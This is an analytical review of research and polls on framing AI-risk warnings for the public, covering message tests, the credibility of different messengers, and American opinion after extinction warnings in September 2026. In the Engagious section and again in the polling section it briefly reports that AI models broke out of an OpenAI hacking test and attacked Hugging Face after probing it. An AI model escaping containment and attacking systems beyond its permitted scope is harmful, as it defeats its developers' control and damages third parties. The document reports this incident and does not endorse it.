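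A theme's rank also depends on which other themes are tested, and the American test included no messages about the environment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, environmental harms ranked first on an index of willingness to act, scoring 100 against 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction. Both studies put extinction last, but jobs might not have come first in the American test if it had included messages about power bills and water shortages.

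Both studies also predate the warnings of September 2026. The American survey took place within two months of the news about Raine, whose death focus-group participants repeatedly mentioned. That timing may have helped the messages about children.

### Whether a compelling message changes anything

Trippenbach and colleagues give good reasons for using MaxDiff. When people rate messages one at a time, many give high marks to everything, so it's hard to tell the messages apart. Some people are also harsher judges than others. MaxDiff's forced choices avoid both problems and are easier than ranking 18 messages from best to worst. They also show roughly how far apart the messages are, which a simple ranking doesn't.

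These advantages matter most to a campaign that has already decided to send a message and needs to choose which one. They are less useful for finding out whether any of the messages will work, because the survey had no control group that read nothing and didn't let people answer that none of the messages would move them. As Ana and Ben show, a message can be very effective even if it ranks last, and the top-ranked message can have no effect.

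The paper adds that forced choices resemble real decisions, in which people have to prioritise. That is true of someone deciding which of several causes to support, but a person who gets a leaflet about AI usually decides whether to act on it or throw it away, without comparing it with three others.

The survey also recorded only what people found compelling. Its results contain no signatures, letters or donations, although the paper introduces the survey as a way to learn which topics "truly drive action". People can be wrong about what would move them, and few of those who told Battiston's team that they would sign a petition did.

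Participants in the Seismic team's own focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the risk to their jobs with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Battiston's warning about jobs fits this pattern, since it made people more likely to want politicians to intervene but no more willing to sign a petition. Harm to a child may be easier to turn into a political demand, because nobody expects the child to solve the problem.

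The message test took place only in the United States, and its result for jobs may not apply elsewhere either. The paper cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of Europeans viewed AI and robotics at work positively, and a German study that found no sizeable effect of AI on workers' well-being or mental health. It notes that workers in these countries generally have stronger legal protection than Americans.

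The most useful next step would be to test the winning and losing messages in a randomised experiment with a control group and a real petition. *Messages, frames and messengers* predicts that if a neutral organisation tested messages on seven segments of the British public, it would find warnings about present harms more effective in most of them. The post also predicts modest effects, and it describes the Seismic paper as a single report arguing for one strategy.

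### Who might act, and for which rules

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also recommends focusing on people who are both worried about AI and likely to take part in politics. In a separate survey, Seismic asked people in five countries to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, then used statistical clustering to sort them into 20 segments. The paper highlights two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, use AI heavily but fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, worry less about their own jobs and more about society, and 60 per cent think there isn't enough AI regulation.

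This helps in choosing an audience but doesn't show which message would persuade it, because the paper reports the message results by demographic group and not for these two segments. World Guardians also worry about AI making decisions in war and politics, so they might respond better to warnings of catastrophe than the general public does.

The paper argues more broadly that campaigns about everyday harms can produce rules that also protect against catastrophe. Its main example is suicide linked to AI chatbots. Public anger about such deaths could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. The paper compares this to how separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into a broader environmental agenda.

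Trippenbach and colleagues caution that this may not happen. Lawmakers could settle for age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without creating a regulator that could handle larger risks. Campaigns could also provoke industry opposition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is more hopeful because Britain's Online Safety Act grew far beyond the case of Molly Russell, whose father campaigned against harmful content on Instagram after her death. But the paper calls the overlap between rules on everyday harms and rules on the most advanced AI its least proven claim.

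The example of suicide also supports a campaign about children better than one about jobs. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm is an obvious reason to test chatbots before release. Job loss, the theme that scored highest, is a weaker argument for safety rules because a model can pass every safety test and still replace an accountant.

### Experiments on how to explain AI bias

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* draws on experiments that had a control group. It comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues. The institute published its recommendations in March 2026 and a methods supplement in May. The research involved 8,255 people, including 7,867 in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Interviews and focus groups continued until August 2024.

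The experiments randomly assigned people to read one of 32 short messages or none. Most messages were about bias in AI, the human choices behind it or the power of the companies that control it. None compared these harms with extinction, so the experiments can't show which kind of warning works better.

FrameWorks asked people about policies such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. But its published results don't include effects on policy support, so they don't show which messages raised it or by how much. They cover only changes in what people believed about AI:

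| Message | Belief | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | Up 1.8%, not significant |
| AI echoes the biases and interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | Up 6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | Down 4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | Up 3.6%, marginally significant |
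| Two messages about the people who build and use AI | AI doesn't need humans | Down 4.4% and 6.2%, one only marginally significant |

Even some of these small changes may be due to chance. With 32 messages and at least five sets of questions, the researchers could make about 160 comparisons with the control groups. If no message had any effect, about eight of those comparisons would still appear significant by chance, and the FrameWorks Institute describes no correction for this.

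The FrameWorks experiments could also have missed a change in policy support of the size found elsewhere. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people, giving a margin of error of roughly 0.18 standard deviations. In other experiments, warnings about AI's nearer harms changed answers to policy questions by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

Many of FrameWorks' messages emphasised harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities". In Ali's pandemic experiments, a similar emphasis reduced support for redistribution. If FrameWorks published its policy results by party and race, campaigners could better judge whether warnings about biased AI also reduce support for policy.

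The interviews provide only weak evidence about policy. After reading about the power behind AI, people talked more about solutions such as data transparency and industry regulation. But one of the texts included a call to hold corporations accountable, so people may have been repeating what they had read.

The interviews and focus groups also suggest that some ways of explaining AI's present harms can make people less afraid of catastrophe. FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and adding that it isn't conscious. This explanation seemed to reassure some participants who had said that AI might one day take over. In the focus groups, examples of unfair policing, health care and child welfare also moved the discussion away from existential threats.

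FrameWorks considers this shift an advantage because it wants people to focus on harms they can influence. But it could be a serious drawback for campaigners who want protection from both bias and catastrophe. The reassurance also rests on a weak argument, since an AI system doesn't have to be conscious to escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

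## AI: who gives the warning, and distrust of the firms

Many of the best-known warnings of an AI catastrophe come from people who run AI companies. Whether the public believes a warning may depend on who gives it as well as on what it describes. In the summer of 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious replaced three executives' names in a script with a real incident between two rounds of focus groups. It found that catastrophe became much more believable to participants.

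Both rounds used dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Researchers can see how the audience reacted to each line, and a moderator can ask the group why a line did well or badly. Dial tests are good for finding lines an audience dislikes, but without a comparison group they can't show whether a script changed anyone's opinion.

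### Three executives and one incident

The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The argument in the July script was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

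For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that in July 2026, AI models broke out of an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals, and Engagious credits the incident with a "sizable persuasive effect".

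There are reasons to be cautious about this. The published summary doesn't say how many people took part. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August groups may already have been easier to convince. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics. And it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising.

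The biggest problem is that Engagious removed the executives from the script at the same time as it added the incident. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives, or they may have wanted an example. To tell which, Engagious would have needed two more scripts, one with both the executives and the incident and one with neither. Liberals may also have been easier to convince whoever was speaking, since 61 per cent of them worry about AI ending humanity, compared with 44 per cent of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

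There is still good reason to expect a real incident to make a catastrophic warning, in particular, more believable. People can check a warning about lost jobs against what is happening where they work, but they can't check a warning about extinction that way, so they have little to go on if they distrust the speaker. The Hugging Face incident gave them evidence that did not depend only on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

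The tests don't show whether catastrophic framing works better than immediate-harm framing, because Engagious planned from the start to combine them. The script it recommends starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the incident, and then describes catastrophe. The incident did limited damage, but the script used it to make a much larger future harm believable.

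The script ends with six policies:

- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks;
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents;
- they would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips;
- states could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing;
- citizens would have more say over data centres.

In July, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that a campaign can keep people's support for rules even when a distrusted messenger fails to make them worry. However, the participants had just heard a script in favour of the policies, and a say over data centres has little to do with catastrophe. Engagious doesn't report whether the incident strengthened support or made anyone more likely to vote on the issue.

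### Scientists whom people consider competent but don't trust

Campaigners who want to avoid quoting executives could quote scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a national panel of American adults about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People answered 13 questions about each group on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. The table shows four of the questions and the political gap on all 13 combined.

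| | AI scientists, February 2025 | Climate scientists, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences (a low score means people see more of them) | 2.33 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all questions combined | 0.28 | 1.32 |

AI scientists scored almost as well as climate scientists on competence but much worse on trustworthiness. Their worst score was on unintended consequences. People probably doubt AI scientists' motives or caution more than their expertise.

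Low trust of this kind might weaken warnings less than reassurances. Someone who thinks AI scientists are skilled but careless has reason to take their warnings seriously, even while doubting their claims that a system is safe. Walter and colleagues did not test this, because they asked about the scientists themselves, not about their statements.

The smaller political gap is more encouraging for campaigners. Ideology explained 31 per cent of the variation in people's views of climate scientists, but only 2 per cent for AI scientists. Conservatives will therefore be much more suspicious than liberals of a climate scientist who gives a warning, but about as suspicious as liberals of an AI scientist who does so. In the pandemic experiments by Flores and colleagues, experts had the same advantage over politicians, whose plans lost support among people on the opposing political side.

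Attitudes to AI itself are similar across the parties too. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. But the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so people who agree about the technology may not trust the same people to explain it.

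Walter and colleagues also asked about AI scientists as one group, although some work for the companies and others for universities. The score of 2.97 covers both, and separate scores might have been very different from each other.

### How little people trust the companies

Recent polls show widespread distrust of AI companies and their leaders. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 3 per cent of American adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45 per cent had none. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a CNN poll about the companies and a Pew Research Center survey about the government. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) covers a Morning Consult poll on who should make decisions about AI.

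| Who | Trusted to do what | 2026 poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Nothing specified | Quinnipiac, September | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| AI companies | Do what is best for their users | CNN, June | 69% a little or not at all |
| Chief executives of AI companies | Make decisions about AI | Morning Consult, May | 13% a lot; 34% not at all |
| Independent scientists | Make decisions about AI | Morning Consult, May | 54% a lot or some |
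| Congress | Make decisions about AI | Morning Consult, May | 36% |
| US government | Regulate AI effectively | Pew, February | 67% sceptical |

None of these questions measures whom people would believe if they heard a warning. Someone might want independent scientists to make the decisions and still think a chief executive knows more about what the next model can do. The Morning Consult figures also come from a network whose annual gala sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, though the results do not make the industry look good.

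Distrust is less common among people who use AI a lot. Morning Consult asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress. Among all adults, 34 per cent chose their member of Congress, 26 per cent chose the chief executive and 40 per cent were unsure. Among the heaviest users, who make up about 18 per cent of adults, 44 per cent chose the chief executive and 34 per cent chose their member of Congress. A warning from Altman or Amodei might work better on heavy users than it did on Engagious's conservatives, but this is a guess based on a question about regulation.

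### Warnings as salesmanship

Distrust could make people dismiss a company's warning as advertising. In the Fortune commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that AI companies need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that few things sound more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, who studies media and culture, replies that even a sincere warning can help sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it to. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars.

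This matters for persuasion because people usually take a statement more seriously when it seems to go against the speaker's interests. A car maker that says its own brakes are faulty is easy to believe. An executive who says that AI could kill everyone seems to be making the same kind of admission, unless the listener thinks the danger helps sell the product. Employees who resign have a stronger claim to be acting against their interests, but Serazio treats Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, just like the executives' warnings.

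*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, is much angrier. It calls such warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Jones thinks people who hear repeated alarming predictions stop knowing what to believe. They may suspect that talk of extinction covers up everyday harms such as bias and copyright theft. When companies ask for regulation, people may suspect them of seeking rules that burden smaller rivals, a form of regulatory capture.

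Jones still calls the threat "very real" and names AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. He complains that exaggeration makes people take those dangers less seriously. But he weakens his case by listing loss of control among the fears that have not come true, because three months earlier observers had described the Hugging Face incident to Booth as the first real-world case of it.

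The same criticism can apply to immediate-harm framing. Jones reasonably includes the companies' predictions about jobs among his examples of hype. An employer might buy software because its maker says it can replace half the accounts department, but few customers want a product that might cause human extinction. An executive's warning about jobs could therefore sound even more like an advertisement than a warning about catastrophe would. A trade union could give the same warning about jobs without anything to sell, though it would have interests of its own.

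Neither Serazio nor Jones measured how the public reacts. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given the share who distrusted the companies' leaders, at least 47 per cent of Americans must have been both concerned and distrustful, so distrust doesn't stop people from worrying. They may worry because of the leaders' warnings, something else they have read, or their distrust of the people in charge of the technology.

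### Distrust as a reason for outside rules

Distrust can also be an argument for regulation. If the companies can't be trusted to test their own systems, someone else should do it. In its recommended script, Engagious argues for regulation on the grounds that the leading companies are not taking safety seriously. Quoting Altman and Amodei in the same script would be awkward, since the audience would have to believe them about the danger but not about their efforts to prevent it.

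*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. Earlier studies cited in the paper found a similar pattern with the fuel industry. These are only correlations, though, and people who dislike regulation in general may trust companies more for that reason.

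The Quinnipiac poll is consistent with this pattern, since 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. At least 60 per cent must therefore have both supported the standards and distrusted the companies' leaders. But with support that high, most people who trusted the leaders may have supported the standards too, so the poll can't show that distrust was why people supported them.

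People also want to penalise the companies for very different kinds of harm. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against stopping states from regulating AI. They asked whether companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations. The shares in favour were:

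- 70 per cent if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide;
- 70 per cent if it gave instructions to a terrorist;
- 69 per cent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant;
- 58 per cent if it caused a major error in a legal case;
- 43 per cent if it gave a student incorrect help with studying.

Support was about the same whether the harm was a teenager's death or either of two events that could kill many people. The choice between catastrophic and immediate-harm framing may therefore matter less for a campaign about liability than showing that the harm is serious and that a company is responsible. However, respondents only answered survey questions and did not read a persuasive message about either kind of harm.

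Using distrust of AI companies to argue for regulation is difficult because many people also distrust the government. Bullock and colleagues found that people with more trust in government were more supportive of both slowing AI development and banning some systems, so distrust of companies may increase support for such policies while distrust of government may reduce it. In the threat-and-efficacy model, someone who fears AI but doubts that the government can control it is less likely to support a law.

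Confidence in the government also seems to depend on who is in power. According to ABC News, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively rose from 54 per cent in 2024, under a Democratic president, to 74 per cent in 2026, under a Republican. Among Republicans, it fell from 70 to 61 per cent.

The focus groups suggest that proposing specific measures could reduce this problem. Conservatives accepted government regulation only grudgingly, but were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Liberals liked the specific measures too, although some expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. A campaign that relies on distrust of the companies may therefore need to explain who would enforce a rule and why that body would do better.

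### Changing only the speaker

To measure how much the messenger matters, researchers have to keep the warning the same and change only who gives it. Brodeur and colleagues came close to this by attributing their texts on AI and the environment to either a scientist or a journalist. The text criticising AI lowered people's ratings of AI's environmental impact by 28 points on the 200-point scale when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist.

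The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured: how much people preferred an AI-enabled fridge to a traditional one. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Hafner and others that used four messengers, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, to encourage greener home heating. The messenger made no difference in that study, but the way the message presented the choice did.

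The messenger's effect on policy support is less clear than "little difference" suggests. The scientist's criticism raised support for stricter environmental rules by 7.6 points. The average rise across both messengers was 5.4 points, which implies a rise of about 3 points for the journalist if the groups were equal in size. The margin of error on the difference between the two would be roughly 6 points, so the scientist could have been much more persuasive than the journalist or slightly less.

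The two messengers were also quite similar, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Neither had an AI product to sell. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would discount the same warning from Altman.

Toscano and Stone tested statements by people with very different interests, without telling respondents who had made them. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is working against "the working man". Only 38 per cent agreed with Altman that AI would bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress. These figures therefore measure how popular the ideas were. Showing the names to half the respondents would also have tested whether Altman's name made his statement less convincing, or the Pope's made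 his more so.

In another part of the same survey, Toscano and Stone did randomly vary who proposed a policy. They told respondents that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters responded well to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. That is encouraging for campaigners who need support from both parties, although people are not very good at predicting what would change their vote.

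None of these studies compares how people respond to the same warning from an executive, a departing employee and an independent scientist. Such an experiment would need two warnings, one about catastrophe and one about lost jobs, because distrust may affect them differently. It would also need to measure worry and policy support separately, since Engagious's July participants supported the policies even if they weren't worried about catastrophe.

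An experiment testing whether an executive's name reduces the effect of a catastrophic warning more than that of a warning about jobs would need a large sample. If the difference were 0.1 standard deviations, researchers comparing only an executive with an independent scientist would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They could also attribute the proposed law to different sponsors, because people who believe an executive's warning may still be suspicious of a law that the executive's company supports.

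## AI: the warnings of September 2026 and the polls around them

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers, one of whom was resigning, warned of human extinction, and their warnings spread around the world. At least six polls asked Americans about AI over about the next three weeks. Catastrophic framing had to compete with other news, a president who dismissed the danger and an election campaign, as it would in any real effort to warn the public. But there was no control group, because anyone could have heard the warnings.

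### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he was worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating what AI can do. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

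Hubinger also wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. The BBC reported the estimate, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) repeated it for a technical audience. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. By 16 September, Coxon's post had 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views.

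Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, soon criticized Hubinger's number, objecting that such estimates sound scientific but have no data behind them. Shendruk quoted the post accurately but then described it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", although Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Because of errors like this, people who heard about the number second-hand may have heard quite different forecasts.

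Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain from it.

Some warnings came from outside the companies. In the summer, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In early September he launched an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes another mathematician's decision to join its advisory panel at a colleague's request. Until recently, Gowers had worried more about climate change. He joined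 without first becoming convinced, because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

### What Americans told the pollsters

The firm Public First conducted the first poll online for *Politico*, starting five days after Coxon's post (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Later in the month, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed people by phone and online. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises their results. The table sets the results of both polls beside those of the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September.

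| Poll | Question, as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Politico*, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| *Politico* | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause, or should it continue for its benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the United States developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
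| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac | What should American AI companies do about the pace of development? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |

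The word "could" makes the *Politico* result hard to interpret, because someone may be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and still expect that it won't. "Moderate" is also vague, since one respondent might use it to mean a one in three chance and another a one in a hundred chance.

Among all adults, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and 48 per cent wanted a pause, so at least 15 per cent saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 60 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and 44 per cent wanted a pause, compared with 70 and 58 per cent of Harris voters.

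Landymore concludes that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying", partly because only 26 per cent thought the leaders' warnings were marketing. About half thought the leaders sincerely believed what they said. But a person can think Amodei is sincere but mistaken, and the poll had no question about whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind.

How many Americans want to restrain AI depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In a poll that offered only a pause or continued development, 48 per cent chose the pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, 30 per cent wanted to stop. The option to slow down probably attracted people who would otherwise have chosen a pause, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. From the same Quinnipiac question, a campaign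 for a pause could accurately cite the combined 77 per cent who wanted to slow or stop development, and its opponents could accurately cite the 30 per cent who wanted to stop it.

The public's fears also differ somewhat from Coxon's and Hubinger's. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, after two weeks of news about machines that might kill everyone, 52 per cent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents doing so. In the Seismic message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction also did better than warnings about existential risk. People may therefore be more receptive to a catastrophic message about a terrorist with an AI model than to one about an AI model with its own aims, though Quinnipiac's question didn't mention extinction and could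 also cover fraud or surveillance.

In an AP-NORC poll on government priorities, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People rated each aim separately, so a ceiling effect could hide a preference for one over the other. The result suggests that most of the public already agrees with campaigners, whether they talk about control or jobs.

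### Before and after 8 September

To tell whether the warnings changed people's answers, we need polls from before the warnings. The table lists the closest earlier questions, but only the first row repeats the same question.

| What was measured | Before the warnings | September 2026 | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General outlook | AI will do more harm than good in daily life: 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac) | 53% (Quinnipiac) | Yes |
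| Risk perception | 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, May–June 2026 | 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk (*Politico*) | No |
| Worry | 80% were concerned about AI, March 2026 (Quinnipiac) | 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac) | No |
| Policy support | 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, earlier in 2026 (Annenberg) | 63% of Republicans said it had not done enough (CNN) | Nearly |
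| Policy support | 86% of likely voters wanted an off switch for the most powerful AI, June 2026 | 86% of adults supported independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | No |
| Salience | 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, May–June 2026 | Nearly two-thirds of voters called AI and data centres extremely or very important to their vote (CNN) | No |

The May and June figures for voters come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The off-switch figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and CNN's results come from The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* (2026).

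Differences between the poll questions, shown in the last column, could entirely explain each apparent change after the warnings: more than twice as many people fearing extinction, slightly less worry, and AI becoming ten times as important to voters. "At least a moderate risk" is easier to agree with than "likely". People can be concerned about AI in general without being concerned about human survival. A voter can call ten issues very important but can put only two in the top two. CNN's question also added data centres, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to extinction.

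The ten-point rise among Republicans looks more promising because the questions were so similar, but two pollsters can differ by nine points on this subject even with no warnings between their polls. Before September, Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of all adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 65 per cent.

On Quinnipiac's question about daily life, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good went from 55 per cent in March to 53 per cent in September. If September's sample was about as large as March's (1,397 adults), the margin of error on the change is just under five points, so a true rise of more than about three points is unlikely. This is decent evidence that the warnings did not worsen people's general view of AI. It is much weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because someone who has just become frightened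 for humanity's future may still expect AI to be useful at work.

### Why a rise would not have proved much

Quinnipiac's figures also show that an earlier trend could easily be mistaken for an effect of the warnings. The share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in the 11 months before March 2026. At that pace, it would have reached about 61 per cent by September even if Coxon had never posted anything, and news reports would probably have credited the warnings with the extra six points. However, two polls are too few to establish a trend.

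Americans already viewed AI negatively for other reasons. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters that ended on 3 March, 57 per cent said AI's costs outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). In an April Fox News poll, voters said AI hurt privacy more than it helped by 63 to 13 per cent, and job creation by 56 to 21 (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). Quinnipiac found that the share of workers concerned about AI making their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent in the year to March. Fear of catastrophe also predated the September warnings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards.

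The effects of the summer's events are harder to separate from those of the warnings. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and on 16 September news came out that OpenAI's agents had probed the company for weaknesses two months before the attack. The news came the day after *Politico*'s interviews ended and before AP-NORC's began. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could refer to either the attack or the resignation. If the attack also made catastrophe more believable, as Engagious's focus groups suggested, people who would have dismissed Coxon in June may have listened to him in September.

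Between 8 September and the last of the polls, people could have heard Coxon's fear, Amodei's plan for a slowdown, Trump's dismissal and arguments over a local data centre. Trump's position may have discouraged his voters from supporting a pause, much as people in the pandemic experiments were less likely to support policies when the opposing party sponsored them. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September, found that 53 per cent of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. This gap could have formed because one side became more worried or the other resisted, or it could have existed all along, as YouGov's longer trend by ideology partly suggests.

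Daily polling could measure the effect of the warnings better. If a pollster had asked 500 adults a day the same question about extinction throughout the month, comparing the three days before Coxon's post with the three days after Hubinger's reply would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about five percentage points. A trend or a summer incident could hardly explain a jump in that week. The comparison would still miss any change among people who heard the news later.

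A slower option is to repeat an existing survey. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys with the same core questions, from February–March and June–July, each with more than 1,300 people. Asking those questions a third time would let researchers compare answers after the warnings with the trend before them. This would show whether answers changed, but not what caused the change.

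### From concern to votes

Even before September, many voters expected AI to cause a catastrophe but did not treat it as a political priority. Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters found that 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI likely, and 25 per cent thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and ranked AI that highly, or roughly one in 13 of those expecting extinction. Among other voters, the figure was about one in 18. Rounding makes both fractions imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to whether voters ranked AI as a leading issue.

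Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is more than the figures show. Someone can worry a great deal about AI and still rank the cost of living and health care first, because they expect a government to act on those issues. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, gave Ortutay and Sanders (2026) a similar reason in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He seems to feel as powerless over the loss of his job as over the robots.

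AI was a newly prominent issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The elections came two months after the most widely read extinction warning in years, but candidates of both parties talked mostly about immediate harms such as job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centres.

Their choice is evidence of what professionals thought would work, and they could have been wrong. Many campaigns had probably settled on their messages before Coxon resigned, and a candidate can more credibly promise to fight a data centre than to prevent human extinction. A local data centre is also something voters can stop.

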